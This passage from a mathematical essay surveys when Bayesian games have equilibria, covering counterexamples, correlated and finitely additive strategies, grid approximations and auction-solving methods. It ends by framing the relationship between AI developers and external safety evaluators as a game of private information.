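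Hellman's game is not zero-sum, because an inactive player can change the other's payoff without affecting its own. The restriction to two players is necessary, because if we add a third player with a single action, who receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs, Hellman's game becomes a three-player zero-sum game that still has no interim ε-equilibrium for small ε.

### Contests for a prize

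Some games are zero-sum in disguise. In a Tullock contest, a standard model of lobbying and research races, two players exert efforts x₁ and x₂, and player 1 wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If the prize is worth V to whoever wins it and effort costs 1 per unit, player 1's expected payoff is Vx₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. Haimanko (2021), in *Equilibrium Existence in Two-player Contests Without Absolute Continuity of Information*, adds the rival's cost to each player's payoff and subtracts half the prize. Player 1's payoff becomes

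Vx₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ + x₂ − V/2,

and player 2's is exactly the negative of this. Neither player can influence the terms added to its own payoff, so incentives do not change. Mamer and Schilling's theorem still does not apply directly, because the chance of winning jumps when both efforts are zero. Haimanko first imposes a small minimum effort, which removes the jump, and then shows that the players' optimal strategies have a limit that is still optimal as the minimum goes to zero.

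The theorem allows the prize and the costs to depend on both players' types. A player's chance of winning must not fall as their own effort rises, and it must be continuous except at zero efforts. If this chance is also strictly concave in the player's own effort and costs are convex, as in the example above, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

In one of Haimanko's examples, player 1's type X₁ is uniform on [0, 1], and player 2's type is either X₁ or X₁/2, depending on a fair coin flip. Player 2 can infer X₁ from a type x above 1/2, but a lower type leaves two possibilities for X₁, x and 2x. Haimanko calls these equally likely, but their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, because halving X₁ puts its values in an interval half as long. The theorem does not depend on this. Neither player always knows the other's type, so information is not nested, and it is not absolutely continuous either.

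The conversion requires both players to value the prize equally. If one values it at V₁ and the other at a different V₂, their total expected value from the prize depends on how likely each is to win, and therefore on their efforts.

### Checking the assumptions in an application

Nesting is the easiest of these conditions to check, since one only has to compare what the players observe. Ruling out that a less informed player observes something a better informed one misses is harder, but a small private observation of this kind may not matter much. Suppose it never changes the player's expected payoff from any action by more than δ, whatever the others do. Then we can solve the nested game in which nobody has the observation, and the player loses at most 2δ by ignoring it.

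To check that a game is supermodular, the modeller has to know whether each player's action raises or lowers the others' incentives at every state, but not by how much. If the effects are strictly positive, small errors in the payoffs do not matter.

Zero-sum payoffs and potentials require exact equalities, which estimated payoffs will rarely satisfy. For two firms with linear demand, a potential exists only if each firm's output has the same effect on the other's price. Einy and Haimanko relax this by allowing a fixed weight for each player, so the two effects may differ if their ratio is the same at every state. Estimated payoffs may still be close enough for an approximate equilibrium. If no payoff differs by more than δ from that of a game in one of these classes, any exact equilibrium of that game is an interim 2δ-equilibrium of the original. Concavity is harder to judge by eye when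 there are many players, because it depends on all their interactions together, as the network example shows. With quadratic payoffs, it can be checked from the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues at each state.

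## Can a wider notion of strategy bring equilibrium back?

The existence theorems so far restrict players' information or payoffs. Another approach is to keep the game unchanged and let players randomise in more ways. They might share a random device, or use probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. Either change restores equilibria in Hellman's game and in the three-player game of Simon and Tomkowicz, but it is less clear that anyone could play these equilibria.

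### A mediator for the digit game

In a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann, a mediator draws a recommendation for every player from a known joint distribution and tells each player only their own. No player can gain by disobeying. Kevin Cotter's *Correlated equilibrium in games with type-dependent strategies* (1991) extends this to Bayesian games by making each recommendation a whole strategy, which tells the player what to do for every type they might have, so the mediator doesn't need to know anyone's type.

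Such a device restores the coordination that the digit strategies lost in the limit. In the matching game that pays 10 for Left-Left and 2 for Right-Right, following the nth digit gives each player 6 on average, but the weak limit is a pair of independent coin tosses, which is not an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the mediator tosses one coin and tells both players either "always Left" or "always Right". If the other player obeys, obeying pays 10 or 2 and disobeying pays 0, so both obey and again average 6. For large n, the digit strategies produce Left-Left on about half of any interval of types and Right-Right on the other half, and the single coin gives the same even split at every type.

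*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) uses Myerson and Reny's term "strategic entanglement" for this effect. Players coordinate on small differences in what they observe, and their actions remain correlated in the limit even though the differences have vanished.

With finitely many actions and bounded payoffs, the same idea works for any information structure, if the mediator knows the types:

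1. Divide each player's types into finitely many cells. Players who see only their cells have an equilibrium by Harsanyi's theorem.
2. For every combination of types, record the joint probability of each combination of actions. As the cells get finer, some subsequence of these joint probabilities converges weakly.
3. Expected payoffs depend only on the joint probabilities, so they converge too. So does the gain from replacing one recommended action with another on a given set of types.

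The mediator recommends actions according to the limiting joint probabilities, and obeying is optimal for almost every type. The digit strategies caused trouble because the fixed-point argument took a separate limit for each player and then multiplied those limits. This argument avoids the problem by taking the limit of the joint probabilities directly.

*Type Correlated Equilibria for Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Cotter, 1994) calls the result a type correlated equilibrium. This equilibrium also requires that a player learn nothing new about the others' types from a recommendation. The limit has this property because every approximating strategy depends only on the player's own type.

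The original concept, in which the mediator recommends whole strategies, is harder to analyze. Stinchcombe found a counterexample to the main step of Cotter's existence proof and gave a different proof. The theorem covers games with private signals, compact action sets, and payoffs that are measurable in signals and continuous in actions. Hellman's game meets these conditions because each of its two players has two actions, and their types together identify the state, so payoffs are a function of the types.

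### Correlated equilibria of the two counterexamples

In Hellman's game we can write down a type correlated equilibrium directly. At each state, the mediator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to recommend U or D to the inactive player. The active player gets the same recommendation if the first sign of the state is +1 and the opposite one if it is −1. An active player who obeys therefore always plays a best reply to the other player's action. At every state, each player's recommendation is equally likely to be U or D, so it does not reveal whether that player is active.

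A similar device works for the three-player game. At a red state, the mediator tosses one coin and gives all three players the result. At a green state, it tosses a separate coin for each red player and recommends to Green the sum, modulo 2, of the two results and the root label. The red players then match Green where it matters to them, and Green follows the parity rule. At green states, Green receives 1000 or 2000 with equal probability, whereas these probabilities are undefined in the game's non-measurable equilibria.

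A public coin would not be enough in either game. If everyone saw the same random number, drawn independently of the state, then for almost every value of that number the players would have to play a measurable equilibrium of the original game, and none exists. The mediator in these two games therefore has to know something about the state, whereas the matching game needs only a public coin.

*Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* distinguishes two ways messages can come to depend on types. The same outside events may affect both, or the players may report their types to the mechanism, which makes the outcome a communication equilibrium.

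Reporting works in Hellman's game, and each player needs to report only the level at which it would be active and the first sign at that level. The player with the lower level is the active one. If both report the same level, the mediator sends them independent coin tosses. A player gains nothing by lying, because the other player's action is a fair coin toss whatever the first player reports, and the recommendation that follows an honest report is already the best reply to the outcome of that toss.

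So correlation solves the existence problem with instructions that people could follow, but the theorist has to add a mediator to the game. If two firms have no mediator and cannot talk to each other, correlated equilibrium does not predict what they will do. Its predictions are also less precise, since the correlated equilibria of a game include all its Nash equilibria and usually others.

### Choosing a number just below 0.8

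The other enlargement keeps the players independent but relaxes the definition of a probability. An ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive probability has to satisfy this only for finitely many events. It can be defined for every subset of a set, which makes every strategy measurable.

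Khan and colleagues illustrate its use with a location game. Customers are spread evenly over [0, 1] and go to the nearer of two shops. Player 1 must locate in [0, 0.8] and player 2 in [0.8, 1], and they share the customers equally if both choose 0.8. If player 2 is at 0.8, player 1 gets almost 0.8 of the customers by locating slightly to the left but only 0.5 by locating at 0.8, so player 1 has no best location and the game has no ordinary equilibrium. A finitely additive strategy can put probability 1 on every interval (0.8 − δ, 0.8) with δ > 0, although no number lies in all of them. Player 1 then locates "just below" 0.8 and receives exactly 0.8. Unlike the tie-breaking rules chosen as part of the solution, this leaves the payoffs unchanged.

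Their main theorem covers every game with bounded payoffs, whatever the sets of players and actions. Each has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies. With finitely many players, the proof is short:

1. Choose a finite list of actions for each player and a number ε > 0. Consider the ε-equilibria of all finite games whose action sets include these lists. By Nash's theorem there are some. Let E be the set of these profiles and all their limits.
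2. Longer lists and smaller ε give smaller sets E, and any finitely many of these sets have a member in common.
3. A finitely additive probability is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each subset of action profiles. By Tychonoff's theorem, such lists form a compact set, so some μ belongs to every E.
4. Convergence here means that the probability of every event converges, so the expected value of every bounded function converges too. Any given action is eventually on the lists, so no player can gain by switching to it from μ.

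Payoffs cannot jump at step 4, however irregular they are. Earlier proofs used a weaker notion of convergence, so they required continuous payoffs or absolute continuity of information.

Khan and colleagues support the concept with several further results. Small changes in payoffs cannot produce equilibria far from all the old ones. In compact games with continuous payoffs, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as those of ordinary equilibria. If a game has ordinary ε-equilibria for every positive ε, some limit of them is an exact finitely additive equilibrium. There are always equilibria that are limits of finite-game equilibria and avoid weakly dominated strategies. They argue that countable additivity loses information that matters to the players. If two players both approach 1/2 from below, an ordinary limit puts both at 1/2, so we can no longer tell who was closer.

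This information can change the value of a game. In Sion and Wolfe's game, player 1's equilibrium payoff is 2/5 if both players can get equally close to 1/2, and 1/3 if player 2 can get closer. Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a continuum is incompletely specified until the modeller says which large finite sets the continuum represents. One may also see this dependence as a drawback, because zero-sum games are supposed to have a single value.

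### When separate strategies do not determine the payoffs

Finitely additive strategies can also make expected payoffs depend on the order in which we average, as an older example by Abraham Wald shows. Two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Suppose each player chooses using a finitely additive probability that gives every finite set of numbers probability zero. Given any particular number from one player, the other player's number is almost surely larger. The player whose number we average over first therefore has an expected payoff of 1.

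Khan and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium as a joint probability rather than a list of individual strategies. The probability that player 1 chooses from one set and player 2 from another must be the product of the individual probabilities, but this rule does not fix the probability of events such as "player 1's number is larger". In Wald's game, every joint probability consistent with the two strategies is an equilibrium, and player 1's payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. Even a player who is certain to lose has no profitable deviation, since any particular number would also lose. If we allow only limits of finite equilibria, player 1's possible payoffs are −1, 0 and 1.

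The same thing happens in Hellman's game if we treat each player's whole measurable strategy as a single action. Suppose both players cut the game off at level K, as they did earlier at level 10. Let a finitely additive probability choose K, giving each set of whole numbers probability 0 or 1 and each finite set probability 0, so that K exceeds any given number with probability 1. If the joint probability assigns probability 1 to both players using the same K, neither can gain by deviating, because the average loss from the cutoff goes to zero as K grows.

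But under another joint probability with the same two individual strategies, O's cutoff is always later than E's. E's actions then fit O's only half the time, and E could do better. So although neither player sends a message, they still have to coordinate on a joint probability, which their separate strategies don't determine. Khan and colleagues would answer that the players do randomise independently in each finite game, and that the joint probability only records how the limit was taken. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but a player in the infinite game still needs to know which limit to use.

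### A colouring rule that defeats finitely additive measures

In 2023, Simon and Tomkowicz published a game to challenge what they describe as a widespread belief in economics, that finitely additive measures work whenever countably additive ones fail. They put the finitely additive probability on the states, while Khan and colleagues put it on the strategies.

The game starts from a colouring rule, like the earlier rule for sending arrows. The colour of a point x depends on images of x under transformations that preserve probabilities. Simon and Tomkowicz call a rule paradoxical if some colouring obeys it almost everywhere, but no such colouring is measurable for any finitely additive measure that extends the original probability and is preserved by the transformations.

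In the 2023 rule, each point x has a label, 0 or 1, from a fair coin toss, and two descendants, T₁x and T₂x. Going to the first descendant three times and then to the second leads to the same point as going to the second and then three times to the first. There are no other coincidences of this kind. The colours are 1, 2 and 3, with 1 following 3. When every point has a single colour, the rule is:

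- If x has label 1, it takes the colour after that of T₁x.
- If x has label 0, it takes the colour after that of T₁x if either T₁x has colour 3 or T₂x has colour 1, but not both. Otherwise it takes the same colour as T₁x.

Suppose first that the label almost never affects the colour. Then x always takes the colour after that of T₁x, and because T₁ preserves probabilities, each colour has probability 1/3. But the rule implies that whenever a point x with label 0 takes the next colour, exactly one of x and T₂x has colour 1. The same must hold for points with label 1, since the label makes no difference here. Because T₂ also preserves probabilities, colour 1 has probability 1/2, which contradicts the value of 1/3. Felix Hausdorff's paradox about decomposing a sphere uses the same contradiction between 1/2 and 1/3.

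Now suppose the label matters on a set of positive probability. The coin tosses then mix the colours, and Simon and Tomkowicz show that the colours of unrelated points are independent. The three colours must therefore have probabilities 3 − √7, 3 − √7 and 2√7 − 5, or about 0.3542, 0.3542 and 0.2915. But T₁x and T₂x are not quite unrelated, because the two paths from x lead to a common point. A calculation that starts from this common point gives about 0.3546, 0.3549 and 0.2905. A measurable colouring cannot have both sets of probabilities.

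The argument uses only finitely many events at a time, so countable additivity would not affect it. The rule has solutions, but constructing them requires Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice.

### From colours to a two-player game

To turn the rule into a game, Simon and Tomkowicz make three copies of every point, labelled a, b and c. Player 2 knows the point but not the copy. Player 1 cannot tell copy a of a point x from copy b of any point whose first descendant is x, or from copy c of any point whose second descendant is x. Both players consider the three copies equally likely.

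Player 1 chooses a colour. Player 2 chooses two colours, one to match player 1's colour at T₁x and the other to match it at T₂x. Player 1's payoff is 1 for choosing the colour that the rule prescribes given player 2's choices, and 0 otherwise. Small payoff differences that vary from point to point ensure that player 2 is almost never indifferent. Player 2 therefore almost never randomises, so neither does player 1. An equilibrium then amounts to a colouring that obeys the rule.

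For small enough ε, no ε-equilibrium of this game is measurable with respect to any finitely additive measure that extends the prior and respects the players' beliefs. This holds even for ex ante ε-equilibria. Simon and Tomkowicz do not calculate how small ε must be, but it probably has to be very small, because the two sets of colour probabilities differ by at most 0.001.

A measure respects the players' beliefs if it meets, for every player, the averaging condition that defines a prior. Without this condition, some finitely additive measure makes every set measurable, so even a non-measurable equilibrium has an average payoff. One could object that the condition is unnecessary, since types decide by their own beliefs and the measure over all states need not agree with them. Simon and Tomkowicz reply that the average would then have nothing to do with the payoffs that the types expect. They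 also change the game so that the discrepancy affects incentives, by adding a large number M to an action's payoff at one state and subtracting it at another that the player considers equally likely. No type's expected payoff changes, but a measure that gives the two states different probabilities would make the action look much better or worse on average.

Finitely additive measures on the states do work in Hellman's game. We can cut the components at level n and redistribute probability within each finite piece in the prior's proportions. Only a few information sets cross the cuts, so as n grows, we get in the limit a measure that is defined for every set of states and is consistent with all the players' beliefs. The non-measurable equilibria then have average payoffs. This is why the later example needed a branching structure that a few cuts cannot divide.

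One player in the 2023 game has infinite information sets. Simon and Tomkowicz conjectured that two-player games with only finite information sets can have the same property. The rule with ten neighbours in *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action* was a step toward such a game, since its game has finite information sets.

### Why both results are true

The theorem of Khan and colleagues also applies to the 2023 game, because payoffs are bounded and each player's measurable strategies can be treated as a set of actions. The game therefore has an equilibrium in their sense, although no measurable strategy profile is even approximately an equilibrium.

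The two results don't contradict each other because they are about different objects. In Khan and colleagues' theorem, players randomise over whole strategies before they learn their types. Every strategy in the mixture is measurable in the ordinary sense, and the prior over states is unchanged. Simon and Tomkowicz instead ask for one rule that gives each type a colour or a lottery over colours, and for a measure over states that can average the results.

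We can usually convert an ordinary probability mixture over strategies into such a rule by calculating how likely each type is to take each action. The same calculation works for a finitely additive mixture, but the resulting rule may not be measurable. In Hellman's game with the infinitely distant cutoff, each type's action alternates irregularly between U and D as K grows, and the finitely additive probability selects one of them. For every finite K, the actions below the cutoff satisfy the condition that links each type to its successor, so the selected actions satisfy it at every level and form one of the pure non-measurable equilibria.

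The two results also treat deviations differently. Khan and colleagues require that no single pure strategy be a profitable deviation. When their proof is applied to the three-player game, players in each finite game mix over finite lists of measurable strategies. Such a mixture is equivalent to a measurable rule that specifies how each type plays, and every measurable profile leaves some player able to gain more than 1/1000. So at any equilibrium of a finite game, some strategy that is not on the lists would be a profitable deviation. Adding it to the lists removes that opportunity but creates another, much as someone can always name a larger number in Wald's game. In the limit, no single pure strategy is a profitable deviation, although every finite approximation had one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition departs from the classical one, and defend it by arguing that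 a finitely additive deviation is not defined until one says how to reach it as a limit.

This matters less in Hellman's game, because the approximations are ex ante ε-equilibria with ε going to zero, and the players could use one of them instead. The games without ex ante ε-equilibria have no such substitute.

### Acting on one's type alone

To carry out a finitely additive strategy, a player who knows only its type would have to draw a whole strategy and then look up the action for that type. Greinecker and colleagues point out that nobody can construct an explicit example of a finitely additive probability on a measurable space that is not countably additive. If one replaces the axiom of choice with a weaker axiom that suffices for most of analysis, it is even consistent that none exist. They call such a solution "not explicitly usable". In Hellman's game, no physical device could perform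 the draw, and no formula gives the action that the infinitely distant cutoff assigns to a type.

Khan and colleagues would point instead to the finite games that approach the limit, but they see "a large conceptual difficulty" in choosing these games when players have private signals. One method replaces the signals and actions with finite sets, so that players still choose after seeing a signal. Another replaces the set of all strategies with a finite list. Stinchcombe (2005), in *Nash equilibrium and generalized integration for infinite normal form games*, gives a game in which the two methods lead to substantively different strategic situations. Only the second method leads to Khan and colleagues' existence theorem for mixtures over whole strategies, but the first is closer to what a player who knows its type would face.

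## Can a finite grid of types stand in for the continuum?

People who compute equilibria mostly use the first of the two methods that Stinchcombe compares, which replaces each player's signals with a finite set. Every such finite game has an equilibrium by Harsanyi's theorem. It is an approximate equilibrium of the original game if the original types could gain little by deviating from it. A fine enough grid makes this gain as small as we like if the types have a continuous joint density, but the gain may stay large on every grid if the players share a continuous signal.

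### When a fine grid is good enough

In *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*, Huang and Zhu (2021) study two-player games with types in [0, 1] and finitely many actions. They assume the types have a continuous joint density with positive marginals, and that payoffs are continuous in both types. For each n, they solve a game with n equally spaced types per player. As in Milgrom and Weber's proof, they multiply the payoffs by the density so all pairs of types can be treated as equally likely.

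Let sᵢ be the probability that the ith type of a player chooses Left in an equilibrium of the grid game. Huang and Zhu add these probabilities up from the lowest type:

Fₙ(θ) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sⱼ)/n, where j is the largest whole number not above nθ.

Fₙ never decreases as θ rises, however irregular the strategy is. Athey could apply Helly's theorem only to strategies that rise with type, but applying the theorem to Fₙ covers all strategies. It follows that the functions Fₙ converge at every θ along some subsequence of grids, and Huang and Zhu prove that the limit describes an exact equilibrium of the original game. The slope of the limit function at θ is the probability that type θ chooses Left.

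This is weak convergence in another form. The digit strategies also converge in this sense, to F(θ) = θ/2, but this causes no problem here because the density makes expected payoffs continuous.

The theorem does not specify how fine the grid has to be. Huang and Zhu warn that it guarantees nothing at any finite n, and they cite examples by Reeves and Wellman in which a finite approximation is misleading. Their algorithm therefore solves the game on finer and finer grids and checks each solution in the original game until it finds an ex ante ε-equilibrium.

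Their assumptions give an interim guarantee if we know how fast the payoffs and the density change. We divide the unit square into n² equal cells and have every type copy the grid type in its cell. Let ω be the most by which any payoff times the density varies within a cell. Using grid values instead of true values changes each action's density-weighted payoff by at most ω, so no type can gain more than 2ω in weighted payoff by deviating. If the marginal densities are at least m, the profile is an interim ε-equilibrium with ε = 2ω/m. For example, if types are independent and uniform, and payoffs change at a rate of at most 1 in each type, then ω is at most 2/n, and 400 types per player are enough for ε = 0.01.

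The grid needs many more cells if the players observe nearly the same thing. The joint density of their signals is then high near the diagonal and falls steeply on both sides, so the cells have to be much narrower than the errors in the signals.

### Polynomial strategies

Guo and colleagues approximate the strategies before they approximate the types. Their players choose quantities, and each strategy must be a polynomial of degree d in the player's type, so d + 1 coefficients describe it. If payoffs are continuous and each player's payoff is concave in their own action, Kakutani's theorem implies that an equilibrium exists among these strategies. If a subsequence of these equilibria converges uniformly as d grows, its limit is an equilibrium of the original game, but the result does not guarantee that such a subsequence exists.

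In one example, player i's payoff is a₁a₂θᵢ − aᵢ², actions lie in [0, 10], and types are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. If player 2's action averages c, player 1's best action is cθ₁/2 for positive types and 0 for the rest, so player 1's action averages c/8. In equilibrium, each player's average must be an eighth of the other's, so both averages are zero and both players always choose 0. If strategies must be straight lines (the case d = 1), the best reply to an average of c is (c/8)(1 + θ₁), which also averages c/8, so the restricted game has the same equilibrium as the original.

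The remaining step replaces the distribution of types with finitely many points and assigns each point the probability of all the types nearest to it. A polynomial then has to prescribe permitted actions only at those points, so between them its values may fall outside the permitted range.

Hellman's game violates the main hypothesis of both papers. It has no joint density, because the two players know almost the whole sequence of signs without error. Guo and colleagues require the probability that a type assigns to a set of opposing types to vary continuously with the type. In Hellman's game, two types that differ only in one distant sign put all their probability on two disjoint sets of three states. The jump in payoffs when the first sign changes causes no difficulty, since we can place a cell boundary there.

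### Finer and finer grids for Hellman's game

To put Hellman's game on a grid, let each player observe the level at which it would be active, but only the first k signs of the sequence there. Let all types at level K and above play U. We first take K = k + 1. Working backwards from level K, as before, the types at level 1 play the product of the signs they see:

aₖ(x) = x₀x₁⋯xₖ₋₁, where +1 means U and −1 means D.

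Changing the last sign on the grid reverses the action, just as changing the first sign does.

To compare two grids, take m > k and multiply their solutions. The signs that both include cancel, which leaves

aₖ(x)aₘ(x) = xₖxₖ₊₁⋯xₘ₋₁.

This product averages zero, so the two solutions are uncorrelated and agree on exactly half of all sequences. Going from 10 signs to 11 reverses the action of half the types, as does going from 10 to 1000. No subsequence of the solutions converges pointwise.

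Their weak limit is still the fair coin toss, against which every type prefers U. By switching from the coin to U, an active type gains 0.1 at its own state whatever its first sign, or 1/30 after weighting by the probability of 1/3 that it assigns to that state. (At level 1, where the active player knows the state, the gain is the full 0.1.)

The order in which we refine the grid also matters. Suppose we add a level without adding a sign, so that K = k + 2. Types at level 2 play the product of the k signs they see, but O at level 1 does not see the last of these. O therefore faces a fair coin toss, and all its level-1 types play U. In the full game these types know the missing sign, and half of them could gain 0.3 by switching to D. Level 1 has probability 1/2, so O's average gain is at least 0.075, however large k is. With K = k + 1, only types at level K and above make mistakes, and the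 average gain is below 1/2ᵏ.

Both sequences consist of exact equilibria of finite games on increasingly fine grids, but only the first gives ex ante ε-equilibria of Hellman's game with ε going to zero. Neither can give interim ε-equilibria for small ε, because none exist. Someone who looked only at the finite games might even prefer the second sequence, because in it O plays U at level 1 on every grid, while in the first O's actions at level 1 keep changing as the grid gets finer. At level 2 the solution keeps changing in both sequences.

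### Gradient methods for auctions

Most numerical work concerns auctions and usually assumes independent types, so shared signals do not arise. The difficulty is finding any equilibrium on the grid. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the simplest methods, projected gradient ascent. Each bidder assigns probabilities to the possible bids for every type on the grid. At each step, all bidders shift their probabilities in the direction that raises their own ex ante payoff fastest, then adjust them to be non-negative and sum to one.

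Such a process can cycle forever, because each bidder's improvement changes what is best for the others. First-price auctions also violate the monotonicity condition that usually rules out cycling. Yet in experiments the process tends to end up close to the equilibrium.

The standard explanation uses regret, the average amount a bidder would have gained by using the best fixed bid for each type instead of the bids it made. If every bidder's regret goes to zero, their average joint behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no type gains by ignoring the mediator's recommendation and committing to one bid in advance. This set includes all correlated equilibria and often many other outcomes. For two bidders whose values have distribution function F(v) = v², the set contains outcomes far from the equilibrium bid of 2v/3, even on fine grids.

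Bürgermeister and colleagues also rule out profitable deviations of the kind that gradient steps can produce, which leaves a smaller set. They prove that the time average of gradient ascent on any finite grid approaches this set, and they use linear programs to find its member farthest from the equilibrium. For F(v) = v² and a grid with steps of 1/ξ, the mean squared distance between that member's bids and the equilibrium bids 2v/3 falls roughly as 1/(10ξ). At ξ = 30 it is about 0.0033, so a typical distance is 0.06. The linear program for that grid has about 180,000 variables and takes 11 minutes, and they did not try finer grids.

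This is good evidence for the auctions they tested, but they have no proof that the set shrinks to a point in cases like this one. The set shrinks slowly when values are heavily concentrated near the top. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, but practical algorithms estimate them from sampled auctions.

Bürgermeister and colleagues report a distance between bids rather than either kind of ε, and a small distance does not imply a small interim ε. In the opening section's example, where one bidder gives up at values above 0.98, the mean squared distance from equilibrium, averaged over both bidders, is only about 0.0025, but that bidder could gain almost 0.5 at the highest values.

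Other methods represent each strategy by a neural network that maps a type to a bid, so they don't need a separate entry for each type. Jumps in payoffs cause problems for these methods because a bidder just below the rival's bid has no local incentive to bid more, although a slightly higher bid would win. One remedy is to smooth the rules for who wins and what they pay. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) cites a 2025 method by Kexin Huang and coauthors based on approximate best responses. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) cites a 2025 method by Martin and Sandholm that estimates gradients by perturbing strategies jointly.

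### Checking a strategy off the grid

We can test any strategy, however it was found, by asking how much players with types from the original continuum could gain by deviating from it. Searching for better bids with reinforcement learning, as Timbers and coauthors do, gives only a lower bound on this gain, because the search may miss the best deviation. An upper bound must also cover the types and bids that the search did not try.

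Bosshard and coauthors use convexity to bound a bidder's best expected payoff between grid points. When types are independent, the expected payoff from any fixed bid is linear in the bidder's values. The payoff from the best bid is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Between two grid points, it therefore can't rise above the straight line joining the payoffs at those points. However, Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) write in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* that Bosshard and coauthors' error analysis leaves out the errors from sampling and from searching for the best bid.

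Pieroth and Sandholm include all of these errors. For independent types, their method works as follows:

1. Draw N samples of the other bidders' types and compute their bids.
2. For every value and every alternative bid on a grid, calculate the average gain from switching to that bid across the samples. Take the largest.
3. Add a bound on the sampling error and a bound on what the grid could have missed.

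With a probability the analyst chooses, the result is an upper bound on every type's gain, so this ε is interim. The sampling bound alone is fairly wide. With two bidders, payoffs between −1 and 1, and the formula's complexity measure at its smallest value, 1, a million samples give an error of about 0.03 at 95% confidence.

The grid's error depends on how often payoffs jump between neighbouring grid points. If at most v of the N sampled payoff functions jump near any bid, and they otherwise change at a rate of at most L, moving a bid by w changes the average payoff by at most Lw + 2v/N. v stays small only if rivals' bids do not bunch together, so Pieroth and Sandholm require strategies that change neither too fast nor too slowly with type. Most known equilibria meet this condition, except those in which a reserve price or a budget makes many types bid the same amount.

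When types are dependent, each type of a bidder has its own beliefs about the other bidders' types, and a sample almost never contains the same type twice. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore divide each bidder's types into cells and pool the samples within a cell. The resulting ε bounds a bidder's gain from deviating only ex ante. An earlier result of this kind by Balcan and coauthors was wrong because it ignored that a deviation can depend on the bidder's type, and they retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out the error.

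Pooling adds an error that depends on τ, the total variation distance between the beliefs of types in the same cell. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two types assign to the same event. In the earlier example, the two players' signals differ by an error uniform between 0 and 2⁻¹⁰. Two types of player 1 that are s apart have beliefs at distance s/2⁻¹⁰, so keeping τ at 0.01 requires about 100,000 cells, each with enough samples of its own. If the players share the signal exactly, each type is certain of the other player's signal, so τ is 1 in every cell, however small, and the bound is useless. The method therefore fails for the same shared signals that Milgrom and Weber's theorem excludes.

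### Finding an equilibrium that is known to exist

A game with a finite grid of types always has an equilibrium, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Chen and Deng proved in 2006, building on work by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, by an argument similar to the proof of Brouwer's theorem, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the PPAD-complete ones. An ordinary game is a Bayesian game with one type per player, so finding an equilibrium of a Bayesian game is at least as hard.

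Finding an equilibrium remains hard even when a small error is allowed. Rubinstein showed in 2015 that for some fixed ε > 0, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player Bayesian game is PPAD-complete even if the number of actions stays fixed and only the number of types grows. A finite Bayesian game may also have no pure equilibrium, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

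These results describe the worst case, and particular classes of games can be much easier. Huang and Zhu note that linear programming solves any finite two-player zero-sum Bayesian game in polynomial time. For first-price auctions with a common prior, Chen and Peng showed in 2023 that the problem is PPAD-complete under some tie-breaking rules, but that under the uniform rule an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for any fixed ε.

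In Hellman's game, a single backward pass from the last level is enough to solve each of the finite grids above, but the continuum game has no interim approximate equilibrium for these solutions to approach.

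## Could an arrangement among several AI systems or their overseers lack a stable joint strategy?

Hellman's game is artificial, but private knowledge and shared signals are also common when AI systems, developers or overseers deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. It lists information asymmetries among seven risk factors, because private information can stop agents with the same goal from coordinating and lead agents with different goals into conflict. Human overseers also have private information, and since autumn 2026 some of them have worked inside AI companies.

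### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

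Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

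OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They have access to different information. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo gets selected models and records of flagged behaviour, METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

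We can describe such an arrangement as a Bayesian game. A developer's type is everything it knows about its own models, and an evaluator's type is everything it has seen, tested or heard. The developer chooses what to disclose and whether to continue training, and the evaluator chooses what to investigate and what to publish. If the evaluator sees only what the developer also sees, the evaluator's information is nested in the developer's. It is no longer nested if the evaluator runs its own tests or interviews staff in private.

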